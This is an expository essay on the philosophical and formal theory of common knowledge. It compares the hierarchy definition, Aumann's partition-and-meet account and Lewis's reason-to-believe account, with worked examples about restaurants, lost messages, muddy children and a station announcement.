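# Common knowledge as a shared situation, compared with the accounts of Lewis and Aumann

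## What common knowledge is and how knowledge is modelled

A fact is common knowledge in a group when it is fully in the open among the members. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists, linguists and computer scientists use the notion to explain how people coordinate, why conventions persist, and what speakers can take for granted in conversation. They disagree about what makes a fact "in the open".

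The philosopher Jane Heal illustrated common knowledge in 1978 with two restaurant scenes, which Lederman (2017) takes as a starting point in *Common Knowledge*. In the first, two people are having dinner when a man at the next table begins a loud quarrel with his companion. Both diners hear it, and one catches the other's eye and grimaces. In the second, there is no quarrel, but one of the diners drops a piece of potato on the table and tries to retrieve it discreetly, hoping that the other has not seen. The other has seen, but tactfully pretends otherwise. Both diners know about the potato, just as both know about the quarrel in the first scene, but only the quarrel is out in the open between them.

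### Public information and the formal definition

Lederman uses the term "public information" for what the quarrel has and the potato lacks. People learn this everyday notion from examples before they have any theory of it. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, adds the example of two friends who stop to look at a street carnival. It is public that there is a carnival in front of them. One of them is also silently remembering a carnival from her childhood, and that is not public until she starts to describe the memory.

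Common knowledge has an exact formal definition. People have mutual knowledge that p when they all know that p. This is level 1. Level 2 holds when they all know that level 1 holds, level 3 when they all know that level 2 holds, and so on. The finite levels together make up the hierarchy, and in economics and logic "common knowledge" usually means that all of them hold.

Writers use "common knowledge" and related terms differently. Heal used "common knowledge" for public information, and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer used "mutual knowledge" for roughly what others call common knowledge. Ordinary English adds another sense, in which it is common knowledge that Dallas is in Texas. Lederman takes the ordinary phrase to mean that a typical member of the community knows the fact. This can be true even if many members don't know it, in which case the fact doesn't reach even level 1.

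Williams (2021), in *Publicity and Common Commitment to Believe*, describes a standard analysis that equates public information with some variant of the hierarchy stated in terms of belief. According to Lederman, discussions nearly always start by equating public information with the hierarchy, although few authors accept this as it stands. The potato example already rules out the simplest alternative, that public information is only level 1. The interesting question is whether some higher level would be enough.

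### The professor from Maine

Lederman approaches that question through a series of cases from the philosopher Daniel Greco. In one, a professor sets her class a game in which each student writes down the name of a US state without communicating. If they all write the same state, other than the one they are in, each gets $10. Before handing out the paper, she tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine. This is now public, and the students will probably all write "Maine".

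In the next version she whispers the same remark to each student in turn, adding that she is telling nobody else. Every student knows that she is from Maine, so level 1 holds, but no student has any reason to expect the others to write it down.

Suppose instead that she whispers to each student, "I am telling everyone privately that I grew up in Maine, but you are the only one I am telling that I am telling everyone." Now each student knows that every student knows where she grew up, which is level 2. This fact still does not seem to be in the open as it was after the announcement. Lederman adds another clause to the whisper to reach level 3, and further clauses can reach any higher level. The whispers leave each student with a false belief about the others, which sharpens the contrast with the announcement, but Lederman points out that one could rewrite the cases without it.

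If the cases work, no finite level of the hierarchy is enough to make information public. To conclude that public information requires the whole hierarchy, we must also assume that the announcement differs from the whispers only in what the students know about Maine and about one another's knowledge of it.

Lederman thinks one can resist even the claim about finite levels. Suppose a theorist holds that public information is level 4. To reach level 4 by whispers, a student has to understand a sentence like "I told the others that I was telling everyone that I was telling everyone", and has to know that all the others have understood theirs. People are bad at this. In experiments Lederman cites, they did about as well as chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes. So readers who feel that Maine is not public may be picturing students who could not follow the whispers. Those students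 do not have level 4, so the case is not a counterexample to the theory.

This reply works better against the long whispers than the short ones, because nobody has trouble following "I am telling only you", and the whisper about the whispers is not very hard either. The reply therefore cannot save level 1 and gives little help to level 2. Someone who relies on it has to set the threshold higher and then explain why public information begins there.

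One can also resist the further premise. A professor who keeps whispering about her own whispers is behaving very oddly, and perhaps a situation stops feeling open when it is confusing or unfamiliar, whatever levels of knowledge people have. Lederman finds this reply promising too, but concedes that "unusual" is hardly an informative criterion. Neither reply has had much discussion.

### States, propositions and knowledge operators

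Comparing theories of common knowledge requires a notation for who knows what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses a notation that needs only sets.

The model starts with Ω, the set of all possible states. A state is one way things might be, complete in every respect relevant to the problem. A proposition is the set of states in which it is true. The proposition "p and q" is the overlap p ∩ q, and p entails q when every state in p is also in q, written p ⊆ q. The knowledge operator K_i takes a proposition p to the set of states in which agent i knows that p. Since K_i(p) is itself a proposition, another agent j can know it, and K_j(K_i(p)) is the set of states in which j knows that i knows that p.

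For a group N, K_N(p) is the overlap of all the members' K_i(p), the states in which everyone knows that p. That is level 1. Applying K_N again gives level 2, and the hierarchy is the overlap of all the finite levels:

K_N(p) ∩ K_N(K_N(p)) ∩ K_N(K_N(K_N(p))) ∩ …

Here is the potato again, with names for the diners and four states. Let p be the proposition that Ann has dropped a potato.

| State | What happens | Ann knows p | Ben knows p |
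|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The potato lands with a splash; they look at it, then at each other | yes | yes |
| 2 | It falls quietly; Ben notices and hides it | yes | yes |
| 3 | It falls quietly; Ben does not notice | yes | no |
| 4 | Nothing falls | no | no |

Ann cannot tell state 2 from state 3, because Ben looks the same to her in both. Ben cannot tell state 3 from state 4. Each of them can tell every other pair of states apart. Someone knows a proposition when it is true in every state they cannot rule out.

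So p is {1, 2, 3}, and level 1 is {1, 2}. Level 2 contains the states in which both of them know that the state is 1 or 2. Ben knows this in states 1 and 2, but Ann knows it only in state 1, since in state 2 she cannot rule out state 3. Level 2 is therefore {1}, and so is every later level. Heal's potato scene is state 2, where both know p but Ann does not know that Ben knows it.

One can also spell out a level person by person. Level 2 holds exactly when Ann knows that Ben knows, Ben knows that Ann knows, and each knows that they themselves know. For two people, level 2 therefore has four chains, and level 3 has eight.

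The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions on K_i, which the restaurant model satisfies:

- **K1:** K_i(p) ⊆ p. Whatever someone knows is true.
- **K2:** Ω ⊆ K_i(Ω). In every state, everyone knows the trivial proposition that some state or other obtains.
- **K3:** K_i(p₁ ∩ p₂ ∩ …) = K_i(p₁) ∩ K_i(p₂) ∩ … Someone knows a conjunction exactly when they know each conjunct.
- **K4:** K_i(p) ⊆ K_i(K_i(p)). Someone who knows that p knows that they know it.
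- **K5:** −K_i(p) ⊆ K_i(−K_i(p)), where the minus sign means "all the other states". Someone who does not know that p knows that they do not.

K1 separates knowledge from belief, so dropping only K1 gives a model of belief. This treats knowledge as merely true belief. Lismont and Mongin (1995) do the same in *Belief closure*, while admitting that the philosophical defects of this practice are well recognised. K1 also ensures that the levels can only shrink as one goes up, because if everyone knows level n, then level n holds.

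K3 says that someone who knows every conjunct of a conjunction, even an infinite one, knows the conjunction. This seems harmless with two conjuncts, since a person who knows that it is raining and knows that it is Tuesday knows that it is a rainy Tuesday. The hierarchy is an infinite conjunction, so under K3 someone who knows each of its levels knows the whole hierarchy as a single proposition. Without the infinite case, a person might know every level separately and still not know that they all hold.

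K3 also implies monotonicity. If p ⊆ q, then p = p ∩ q, so K_i(p) = K_i(p) ∩ K_i(q), and therefore K_i(p) ⊆ K_i(q). This means that anyone who knows something knows everything that follows from it, which is true of no human being. Lismont and Mongin keep monotonicity even in their weakest system, but they drop K3 there, so a person can believe p and also believe its negation without believing their conjunction.

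Lismont and Mongin report that logicians and computer scientists have fiercely attacked K5. It fails, for example, for someone who has never heard of a certain card game. They do not know its rules, and they do not know that they do not know them, because the question has never occurred to them.

### Fixed points and stages beyond the finite ones

Lismont and Mongin contrast definitions by levels, which proceed step by step, with circular definitions, in which common knowledge appears on both sides. *Common Knowledge and Common Belief* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Verbrugge, 2009) gives a short circular definition in a dialogue among academics: a proposition is common knowledge if everybody knows it and everybody knows that it is common knowledge. The philosopher in the dialogue objects that this is circular. The computer scientist agrees but says the circularity is harmless, comparing it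 to defining an endless stream of zeros as a zero followed by that same stream.

One can treat such a definition as an equation and look for its solutions. Let X stand for the set of states in which p is common knowledge. Then X has to satisfy

X = K_N(p ∩ X).

A set that solves this equation is a fixed point of the operator on the right, meaning that the operator maps the set to itself. In the restaurant example, the operator maps both {1} and {1, 2} to {1}, so {1} is a fixed point and {1, 2} is not. The only other fixed point is the empty set, because nobody can know a contradiction. The greatest fixed point is the one that contains all the others, here {1}.

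The equation can have more than one solution. Theorists take the greatest fixed point, which monotonicity guarantees exists, because if they took the empty set, nothing would ever be common knowledge, even after the splash. To find the greatest fixed point in the restaurant, start with all four states and apply the operator repeatedly. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} becomes {1, 2}, then {1}, and then stops changing.

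With finitely many states, this shrinking must stop after finitely many steps. With infinitely many, it may not, and then one has to continue past all the finite stages. For example, suppose a hall contains a caretaker and infinitely many visitors, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each round the lowest-numbered visitor leaves. The caretaker leaves in the first round that begins with no visitors in the hall. After any finite number of rounds there are still infinitely many visitors, so the caretaker is still there. But each visitor leaves in some finite round, so only the caretaker remains after all the finite rounds. Call this stage ω (omega). Applying the rule once more removes the caretaker too. The empty hall is the rule's only fixed point, and it is first reached at this next stage, ω+1.

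Ordinals are the numbers that label such stages: 0, 1, 2, …, then ω, ω+1, ω+2, …, then ω+ω, and so on. At most stages, we apply the rule to what the previous stage left. A stage like ω has no stage immediately before it, so there we keep what survived all the earlier stages. If the rule is monotone and we start from the full set, the result stops changing at some ordinal, where it is the greatest fixed point. For knowledge, stage ω is the whole hierarchy, and stage ω+1 adds that everyone knows that the whole hierarchy holds. Whether that addition can make a difference, as it does for the caretaker, depends on K3.

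### A short history

David Hume argued in 1740 that people who follow a convention must each know what to expect of the others, but formal study of the subject began much later. The sociologist Morris Friedell wrote a technical report on it in 1967. In the published version, *On the structure of shared awareness* (1969), he modelled sentences of the form "A thinks B thinks …" with an algebra of belief operators. David Lewis's book *Convention*, also from 1969, contains the first full philosophical analysis. Schiffer followed in 1972, and the economist Robert Aumann in 1976 with an account based on what each agent can tell apart. In 1977 Gilbert Harman proposed that common knowledge rests on a situation that includes everyone's knowledge of that very situation, and Jon Barwise made the idea precise in 1988. In 1989 Margaret Gilbert gave an account in terms of what normal people perceive when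 they are together. Friedell's priority went largely unnoticed for decades. In the dialogue by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, the economist says that economists generally credit Aumann with the first formal analysis, and the philosopher says that philosophers credit Lewis.

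## Aumann: common knowledge read off what each agent can tell apart

Economists take their account of common knowledge from Aumann's four-page paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities for everything and then each learn something in private. He proved that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal, no matter how different the things they learned. The proof required an exact definition of common knowledge, which he gave entirely in terms of what each person can tell apart.

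### Partitions

In the restaurant example, what Ann can tell apart sorts the four states into the groups {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. Ben's groups are {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. Groups like these, which cover all the states and never overlap, form an information partition, and each group is a cell. Write Π_i(w) for the cell of agent i's partition that contains the state w. It consists of the states that i cannot rule out when w is the actual state, so the rule for knowledge from the restaurant becomes

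K_i(p) = {w : Π_i(w) ⊆ p}.

A knowledge operator that comes from a partition in this way satisfies K1 to K5. Dekel and Gul point out in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that the converse also holds, so one can recover a partition from any operator that satisfies these conditions. Let Π_i(w) be the overlap of all the propositions that i knows at w. By K3, i knows this overlap, and by K1, the overlap contains w.

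It remains to show that no two of these sets partly overlap. Let v be any state in Π_i(w). By K4, i knows at w that she knows Π_i(w), so she also knows Π_i(w) at v, and Π_i(v) lies inside Π_i(w). Suppose Π_i(v) did not contain w. Then the proposition Π_i(v) would be false at w, so i would not know it there, and by K5 she would know that she did not. Since she cannot rule out v at w, it would follow that she does not know Π_i(v) at v, but she does. So Π_i(v) contains w. The first half of the argument, with v and w exchanged, then shows that Π_i(w) lies inside Π_i(v), so the two sets are the same.

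### The meet, and an example with five states

One partition is coarser than another when each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. The meet of several partitions is the finest partition that is coarser than all of them. It merges cells only where some agent's inability to tell states apart requires it. Aumann defines p to be common knowledge at w when p contains the cell of the meet that w belongs to.

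Chains of states give an easy way to find the meet. If one agent cannot tell state 1 from state 2, and another cannot tell state 2 from state 3, the meet must put all three in the same cell. A state is reachable from w when a chain of this kind leads to it from w, and the cell of the meet at w consists of exactly the reachable states.

Suppose that B finds out whether tonight's concert is going ahead. If it is off, he either tells A in person or sends her a message. If she gets a message, she replies, and the exchange ends there. Messages sometimes go missing without warning to the sender. Let p be the proposition that the concert is off, which is the set of states {1, 2, 3, 5}.

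| State | What happens | Level 1 of p | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B writes, A replies, her reply arrives | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | B writes, A replies, her reply goes missing | yes | no | no |
| 3 | B writes, his message goes missing | no | no | no |
| 4 | The concert is on, and B does not write | no | no | no |
| 5 | B tells A in person | yes | yes | yes |

A cannot tell state 1 from state 2, because in both she gets a message and answers it. She also cannot tell state 3 from state 4, because in both she hears nothing. Her cells are therefore {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. B cannot tell state 2 from state 3, because in both he waits for a reply and gets none, so his cells are {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5}.

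Each agent knows p in those of its cells that lie wholly inside p. For A these are {1, 2} and {5}, so K_A(p) = {1, 2, 5}. For B they are {1}, {2, 3} and {5}, so K_B(p) = {1, 2, 3, 5}. Level 1, where everyone knows p, is the overlap, {1, 2, 5}.

Level 2 applies the same test to {1, 2, 5}. A's cells {1, 2} and {5} pass again. B's cell {2, 3} now fails because it contains state 3, leaving him with {1} and {5}, so level 2 is {1, 5}. When we test {1, 5}, A's cell {1, 2} fails, so level 3 is {5}. In state 5 both know exactly which state they are in, so every later level is {5} too.

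In state 2 both know that the concert is off, but B cannot tell whether his message arrived, so he does not know that A knows. In state 1 he has received her reply, so he knows that she knows. But A cannot tell whether her reply arrived, so she does not know that he knows that she knows. If B confirmed her reply and the confirmation arrived, level 3 would hold and level 4 would fail. Some level fails however many messages arrive, but a single remark in person establishes every level.

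A's partition groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and B's groups 2 with 3. Neither groups 5 with any other state, so the cells of the meet are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}. Since p is false in state 4, it contains only the second cell. By Aumann's definition, then, p is common knowledge only in state 5, which agrees with the table.

State 4 can prevent common knowledge in state 1 that the concert is off, even though both people know it is off and neither regards state 4 as possible. This is because in state 1 A cannot rule out state 2, in state 2 B could not rule out state 3, and in state 3 A could not rule out state 4. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, make the same point with a game of three cards. A player who holds card A knows that she doesn't hold card B, but the model must include the deals in which she does, because her opponent may be unable to rule them out.

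The meet also differs from what the agents could find out by pooling their information. In state 1, A can narrow the state down to {1, 2} and B to {1}, so together they could identify it exactly, as they could in each of the other four states. Yet in state 1 they have common knowledge only that the state is one of the first four.

### Why the meet and the hierarchy agree

The agreement between the table and the meet holds generally, not just in this example. Aumann argued for it using reachability, and Fagin and colleagues prove it by counting steps.

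A step leads from one state to another whenever some agent cannot tell the two apart. No agent can tell a state from itself, so staying in the same state also counts as a step. The states reachable in k steps therefore include those reachable in fewer.

**Level k of p holds at w exactly when p is true at every state within k steps of w.** For k = 1, this is the definition of knowledge, since the agents' cells at w contain exactly the states one step away. Suppose the claim holds for k. Level k+1 holds at w when everyone at w knows that level k holds, which means level k holds at every state one step from w. By supposition, this is true when p is true at every state within k steps of those states, and these are the states within k+1 steps of w. So the claim holds for k+1, and hence for every finite level.

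All the levels of the hierarchy therefore hold at w exactly when p is true at every reachable state, that is, every state a finite number of steps from w.

**The reachable states form the cell of the meet.** Every state is reachable from itself, and chains can be reversed or joined end to end, so reachability partitions the states. This partition is coarser than every agent's, because states in the same cell of an agent's partition are one step apart. It is also the finest such partition, and is therefore the meet. Any partition coarser than all the agents' must keep together states that are one step apart, and so must keep a whole chain together.

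So the whole hierarchy holds at w exactly when p contains the cell of the meet at w, which is Aumann's condition. The proof works for both finitely and infinitely many states. Fagin and colleagues note that the definition by the meet also replaces infinitely many conditions with a single check of whether one set contains another.

In the concert example, p is false only in state 4, which is one step from state 3, two from state 2 and three from state 1. For each of those three states, the number of steps is the level at which mutual knowledge of p first fails.

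Counting steps also explains the puzzle of the muddy children, which Fagin and colleagues work through in detail. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows whether she is muddy. If they all reason perfectly and answer truthfully and simultaneously, the muddy children say no the first k−1 times and yes the kth time.

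When k is 2 or more, every child could already see that someone was muddy before the father announced it. But no child could then tell apart two states that differ only in whether she herself is muddy. One could therefore get from the actual state to the all-clean state in k steps, changing one muddy child to clean at each step, so the proposition that someone is muddy held at level k−1 but no higher. The announcement cuts the all-clean state off from the rest, which makes the proposition true in every state that is still reachable. The first round in which everyone answers no cuts off the states with one muddy child, the second cuts off those with two, and so on until the muddy children can work out that they are muddy.

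Aumann gives a smaller example to show why his theorem needs common knowledge and why level 1 is not enough. There are four equally likely states. The first person's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the second's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the event in question is {1, 4}. In state 1 the first person gives the event a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/3. Each knows the other's figure, so both know they disagree. But the second person cannot rule out state 3. In state 3 the first person could not rule out state 4, where the second would be certain of the event. The meet puts all four states in a single cell, and the second person's probability in that cell is 1/3 in states 1 to 3 but 1 in state 4. The figures are therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, and the theorem does not apply.

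### Public events

In state 5 of the concert example, common knowledge that the concert is off comes from a second proposition, that B has told A so in person. This proposition cannot be true without both of them knowing it.

A public event is a proposition E that everyone knows whenever it is true, so that E ⊆ K_N(E). Since nobody knows a falsehood, this means E = K_N(E). The term comes from the economist Paul Milgrom. Other writers call these propositions self-evident events, and the game theorists Ken Binmore and Adam Brandenburger call them common truisms. In terms of partitions, E is public when no agent has a cell that lies partly inside E and partly outside it. The public events in the example are {5}, {1, 2, 3, 4}, the set of all five states and, trivially, the empty set. The proposition p is not public, because in state 3 it is true but A does not know it.

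A proposition p is common knowledge at w if and only if some public event E is true at w and entails p. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew 2014) uses this form of the result to study how players with different information can coordinate.

For one direction, suppose that E is public, true at w, and entails p. By monotonicity, K_N(E) ⊆ K_N(p). Since E = K_N(E), this gives E ⊆ K_N(p), so E entails level 1. The same reasoning with level 1 in place of p shows that E entails level 2, and so on. All the levels therefore hold at w. For the other direction, suppose that p is common knowledge at w, and let E be the cell of the meet at w. Then E contains w, lies inside p, and is public because, for each agent, it is a union of that agent's cells.

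The first direction requires only monotonicity, not partitions. So a public event that entails p produces the whole hierarchy even for agents who violate K4 and K5. This gives a finite way to establish infinitely many levels, an idea that the theory of shared environments also builds on. The states in which p is common knowledge form the largest public event inside p, which is also the greatest fixed point of the equation in the previous section.

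Common knowledge of p is thus itself a public event, and whenever people have it, they also have common knowledge that they have it. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, concludes that a modeller can discard every state outside the cell of the meet that contains the actual one. In the smaller model, something is common knowledge exactly when it is true in every state. Economists tacitly discard states in this way when they write down a game and leave out the possibility that a player does not know the rules.

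### What the model takes for granted

Partitions require people to know what they do not know, as K5 says. Consider a watchman who knows that the alarm is ringing whenever it rings (state 1), but doesn't think about the alarm at all when it is silent (state 2). In state 1 he can rule out silence, and in state 2 he can rule out nothing. The sets of states he leaves open are {1} and {1, 2}, which overlap, so they don't form a partition. For K5 to hold, he would have to notice in state 2 that he doesn't know the alarm is ringing, realize that he would know if it were, and conclude that it is silent.

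Part of the theory holds without partitions. According to Fagin and colleagues, the link between levels and steps does not depend on them. But steps may no longer run both ways, so the reachable states need not form a cell of any partition. Samet showed in 1990 that the agreement theorem extends to some agents who are ignorant of their own ignorance. His proof drops K5 and keeps K4, and it relies heavily on K1, the condition that people know only truths, according to Bonanno and Nehring's 1997 survey *Agreeing to Disagree*, which takes its title from Aumann's paper. So K5 matters less to Aumann's project than its prominence in the model suggests.

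The model also keeps monotonicity, and so treats everyone as a perfect logician. This assumption is easier to accept if "know" means having information. Berwanger and Mathew use the word this way, so that a player knows whatever one could infer from her observations. Fagin and colleagues do the same for the muddy children, but acknowledge that a child who is not very bright may have enough information to settle whether she is muddy and still fail to work it out. She "knows" in the model's sense, but she will not say yes. The theory can therefore predict what people do only if they actually draw the conclusions that their evidence supports.

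The third assumption has caused the most argument. In state 1 of the concert example, A counts as knowing that B knows p because, given B's actual cells, B knows p in both of the states that A cannot rule out. But if A suspects that B may have forgotten what he wrote to her, she is not entitled to conclude that he knows p. Reading K_A(K_B(p)) as "A knows that B knows that p" therefore assumes that A knows B's partition. The next level requires B to know that A knows it, and the whole hierarchy requires the partitions themselves to be common knowledge.

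Aumann acknowledged this in 1976 as an "implicit assumption" and held that it involved no loss of generality. He defended it at length in 1987, calling it a tautology. A state is supposed to be a complete description of the world, including which other states each agent cannot tell from it. If A is unsure about B's memory, state 2 must be split into two states, one in which B remembers and one in which he has forgotten. After the split, A's doubt about B's partition is an ordinary doubt about which state is actual. Aumann compares the list of states to a dictionary and says it contains no real information about the world.

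He adds that the assumption cannot be a formal theorem, because what people know inside the model are events, which are sets of states, and a partition is not a set of states. When he says everyone knows the partitions, he means "know" in its everyday sense. He also thinks the assumption affects only how we interpret results, since each player needs only her own partition to decide.

Dekel and Gul accept that the assumption makes clear sense in some cases. For example, two firms might each take one soil sample from land that might contain oil, when published experiments have told both of them what samples to expect with and without oil. Each firm then knows what the other might have learned, and knows that the other knows this. But people often come to a situation with their opinions already formed, and there was no earlier time when they all understood how each would get her information.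 Dekel and Gul object that in such cases Aumann's argument shows what would be true of a complete model, but not that one exists or how to construct it.

Their simplest illustration is a state about which we are told only that p is true, agent 1 knows p, and agent 2 does not. This description fits a two-state model in which agent 1 knows that agent 2 does not know p, but it also fits a four-state model in which agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 2 knows p. Anyone who picks one of these models and takes it to be common knowledge adds information that the description does not contain.

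The natural remedy is to describe each state more fully, by listing every true sentence about who knows what about whom. An agent then cannot tell two states apart if, according to the lists, she knows the same things in both. Dekel and Gul show that this produces a model with partitions, and that the model gives every sentence in the lists the correct truth value. But they also describe two models with three agents in which the same sentences of finite length are true, although agent 3 knows that p is not common knowledge between the other two in only one of them. Aviad Heifetz proved that allowing longer sentences does not solve the problem, since similar pairs of models exist however rich the language is.

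Dekel and Gul are unsure how much this should worry anyone. A theorist who decides in advance how many levels of knowledge about knowledge matter can build a model adequate to that depth. They also report that the difficulty seems to disappear when one describes agents by their probabilities, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed.

This may well satisfy an economist, who wants a model that gives correct answers to a definite question, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of what common knowledge is. The definition identifies which propositions are common knowledge among people who already have common knowledge, in the everyday sense, of how each of them gets information. Fagin and colleagues knowingly use the phrase both ways. They call it common knowledge that someone is muddy, which is a proposition inside the model, and also that none of the children is blind, which is a fact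 about how they set up the model. Aumann's partitions account exactly for the first kind of common knowledge but presuppose the second.

The same gap affects the agreement theorem. Aumann extends his tautology to the probabilities that people start from, and concludes that these must be common knowledge too. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that the usual arguments for shared starting probabilities support only the claim that rational people have them, not that people know what they are, let alone have common knowledge of them. Two people may share starting probabilities without realising it, and each can then explain an open disagreement by supposing that the other started with different ones.

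## Lewis: a state of affairs that gives everyone reason to believe

Aumann's model assumes common knowledge without explaining how people come to have it. Lewis had addressed that question seven years earlier, because his theory of convention depended on the answer.

In *Convention*, Lewis first defines a convention roughly as a regularity in behaviour where everyone conforms, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. Driving on the right in the United States is an example. Lewis could not recall particular times he had seen people do it, but he knew he had seen it often. He inferred that American drivers nearly always keep right, and that any driver he met would believe this too, would expect him to believe it, "and so on".

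The expectations covered by "and so on" matter. Suppose each driver keeps right only because she thinks the others keep right mindlessly, like automata. Everyone conforms and expects the others to conform, but they coordinate only because of false beliefs about one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis does not count this as a convention. The mistake can also occur one level up, if each driver thinks the others choose sensibly but take her for an automaton. Ruling out such mistakes at every level requires something like the whole hierarchy, and Lewis wanted to derive that hierarchy from something people could encounter.

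### The definition

Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, examines Lewis's definition clause by clause. It is common knowledge in a group that x if and only if some state of affairs A holds such that:

1. everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds;
2. A indicates to each of them that they all have reason to believe that A holds;
3. A indicates to each of them that x.

Lewis calls such a state of affairs a basis for common knowledge that x.

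For example, Carla and Dan are standing together on a station platform when the loudspeaker announces that the 6.15 will not run. Let A be the state of affairs in which the loudspeaker makes this announcement while they stand there, and let x be the proposition that the 6.15 will not run. Both hear the announcement and see each other, so both have reason to believe that A holds. Anyone with reason to believe that A holds also has reason to believe that the other person heard. And since station announcements are usually accurate, A indicates x to both of them.

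On Lewis's definition, A indicates x to Carla if, were she to have reason to believe that A held, she would "thereby" have reason to believe x. Without "thereby", the definition could be read as an ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever its second half is true. Vromen points out that A would then indicate to Carla everything she already has reason to believe. The loudspeaker announcement, for example, would indicate to her that Paris is in France.

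Indication can be inductive. A does not entail x, because the announcer may have misread the timetable. According to Lewis, what A indicates to someone depends on her inductive standards and background information. For A to indicate x to Carla, she has to understand the language of the announcement and have some experience of stations.

This dependence makes the step to higher levels difficult. A indicates to Carla both x and that Dan has reason to believe A. It does not follow that A indicates to her that Dan has reason to believe x, since he might draw a different conclusion from the same announcement. Lewis says it does follow if she has reason to believe that Dan shares her standards and background information. Because Lewis appeals to "suitable ancillary premises" but gives no formal proof, Vromen concludes that the step has to be treated as an axiom.

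### Cubitt and Sugden's reconstruction

In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden supplied the missing premises. They suppose that each person endorses some logic, which may contain inductive as well as deductive rules. A person has reason to believe whatever she can derive in that logic from what she observes or finds self-evident. A state of affairs A indicates x to her when a rule in her logic lets her infer x from "A holds".

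Write R_i x for "i has reason to believe x" and A ind_i x for "A indicates x to i". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists their axioms as follows:

- **CS1:** (R_i A and A ind_i x) → R_i x. Someone who has reason to believe A has reason to believe what A indicates to her.
- **CS2:** (A entails B) → A ind_i B. A indicates whatever it entails.
- **CS3:** (A ind_i x and A ind_i y) → A ind_i (x and y). If A indicates two things, it indicates their conjunction.
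- **CS4:** (A ind_i B and B ind_i x) → A ind_i x. Indications can form a chain.
- **CS5:** (A ind_i R_j B and R_i(B ind_j x)) → A ind_i R_j x. Suppose i can infer from A that j has reason to believe B. If i also has reason to think that B indicates x to j, then i can infer from A that j has reason to believe x.

CS5 lets one person reason about another's reasoning. As Cubitt and Sugden remark, it requires i to make a deductive inference but doesn't require j to follow any particular rules of inference. Anything i needs to suppose about j's standards is part of the condition R_i(B ind_j x).

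A is then a reflexive common indicator that x if four conditions hold for all members i and j of the group and all propositions y:

- **RCI1:** A → R_i A. If A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it does.
- **RCI2:** A ind_i R_j A. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe A.
- **RCI3:** A ind_i x. A indicates x to everyone.
- **RCI4:** A ind_j y → R_i(A ind_j y). If A indicates something to j, then i has reason to believe that it does.

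RCI1 to RCI3 correspond to Lewis's clauses, except that RCI1 is a conditional, whereas Lewis only requires people to have reason to believe A in the case at hand. RCI4 is the assumption of shared standards. Vromen writes it as A ind_i y → R_i(A ind_j y), so that i reasons from what A indicates to i. This version is closer to Lewis's wording. The levels follow with either version, but the derivation with Vromen's also needs the cases in which i and j are the same person.

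### Three levels from one announcement

The announcement on the platform is a reflexive common indicator that the 6.15 will not run. The table shows the derivation of the first three levels for Carla (c). Swapping the names gives the derivation for Dan (d).

| Step | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R_c A | RCI1, since A holds |
| 2 | A ind_c x | RCI3 |
| 3 | **R_c x** (level 1) | CS1, from 1 and 2 |
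| 4 | A ind_d x | RCI3 |
| 5 | R_c(A ind_d x) | RCI4, from 4: **shared standards** |
| 6 | A ind_c R_d A | RCI2 |
| 7 | A ind_c R_d x | CS5, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | **R_c R_d x** (level 2) | CS1, from 1 and 7 |
| 9 | A ind_d R_c x | as step 7, with the names exchanged |
| 10 | R_c(A ind_d R_c x) | RCI4, from 9: **shared standards** |
| 11 | A ind_c R_d R_c x | CS5, from 6 and 10 |
| 12 | **R_c R_d R_c x** (level 3) | CS1, from 1 and 11 |

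Exchanging the names in step 11 and repeating the last three moves gives level 4. The same moves give every finite level, and each new level requires another use of RCI4. Of the five axioms, the derivation uses only CS1 and CS5.

Suppose the announcement is in Danish. Carla and Dan both understand Danish, so both have reason to believe that the 6.15 will not run. But Carla has no reason to think that Dan understands Danish. She can see that he heard the announcement, so step 6 still holds, but step 5 fails, and she has no reason to believe that he has reason to believe that the train will not run. They are in the same position as Ann and Ben with the potato, even though the loudspeaker broadcast the announcement to the whole platform.

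RCI4 as stated covers every proposition y, which is more than the derivation needs. Vromen restricts the condition to x itself and to propositions about who has reason to believe x. Carla and Dan can therefore disagree about almost everything else the announcement might mean, such as whether the railway is badly run. Even so, the condition may often fail. *Frames, reasoning and the emergence of conventions* argues from Lewis's theory that people with different cultures, experience or personalities can understand the same state of affairs differently, and can be wrong about one another's beliefs without ever finding out. Some practices that look like conventions from outside might then persist because people's false beliefs happen to fit together, though Lewis would not call them conventions.

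### Reasons, beliefs and knowledge

The derivation does not guarantee that x is true. If the announcer misread the timetable and the 6.15 arrives after all, the announcement still took place, and Carla and Dan still had reason to believe x at every level. Lewis conceded in 1978 that "common knowledge" was an unfortunate name, because what people share in such cases need not be knowledge, or even true. Vromen considers "common reason to believe" more accurate.

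This makes Lewis's levels differ from Aumann's even at level 1. Carla cannot rule out that the announcer made a mistake. In a partition model, x is then false in some state in her cell, so she does not know x, and level 1 fails. But she has excellent reason to believe x, and all of Lewis's levels hold. In *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, Bozdag and Roy (2025) use this difference to argue that two people who can judge a mast's height only roughly may still have common knowledge, in Lewis's sense, that it is taller than a metre.

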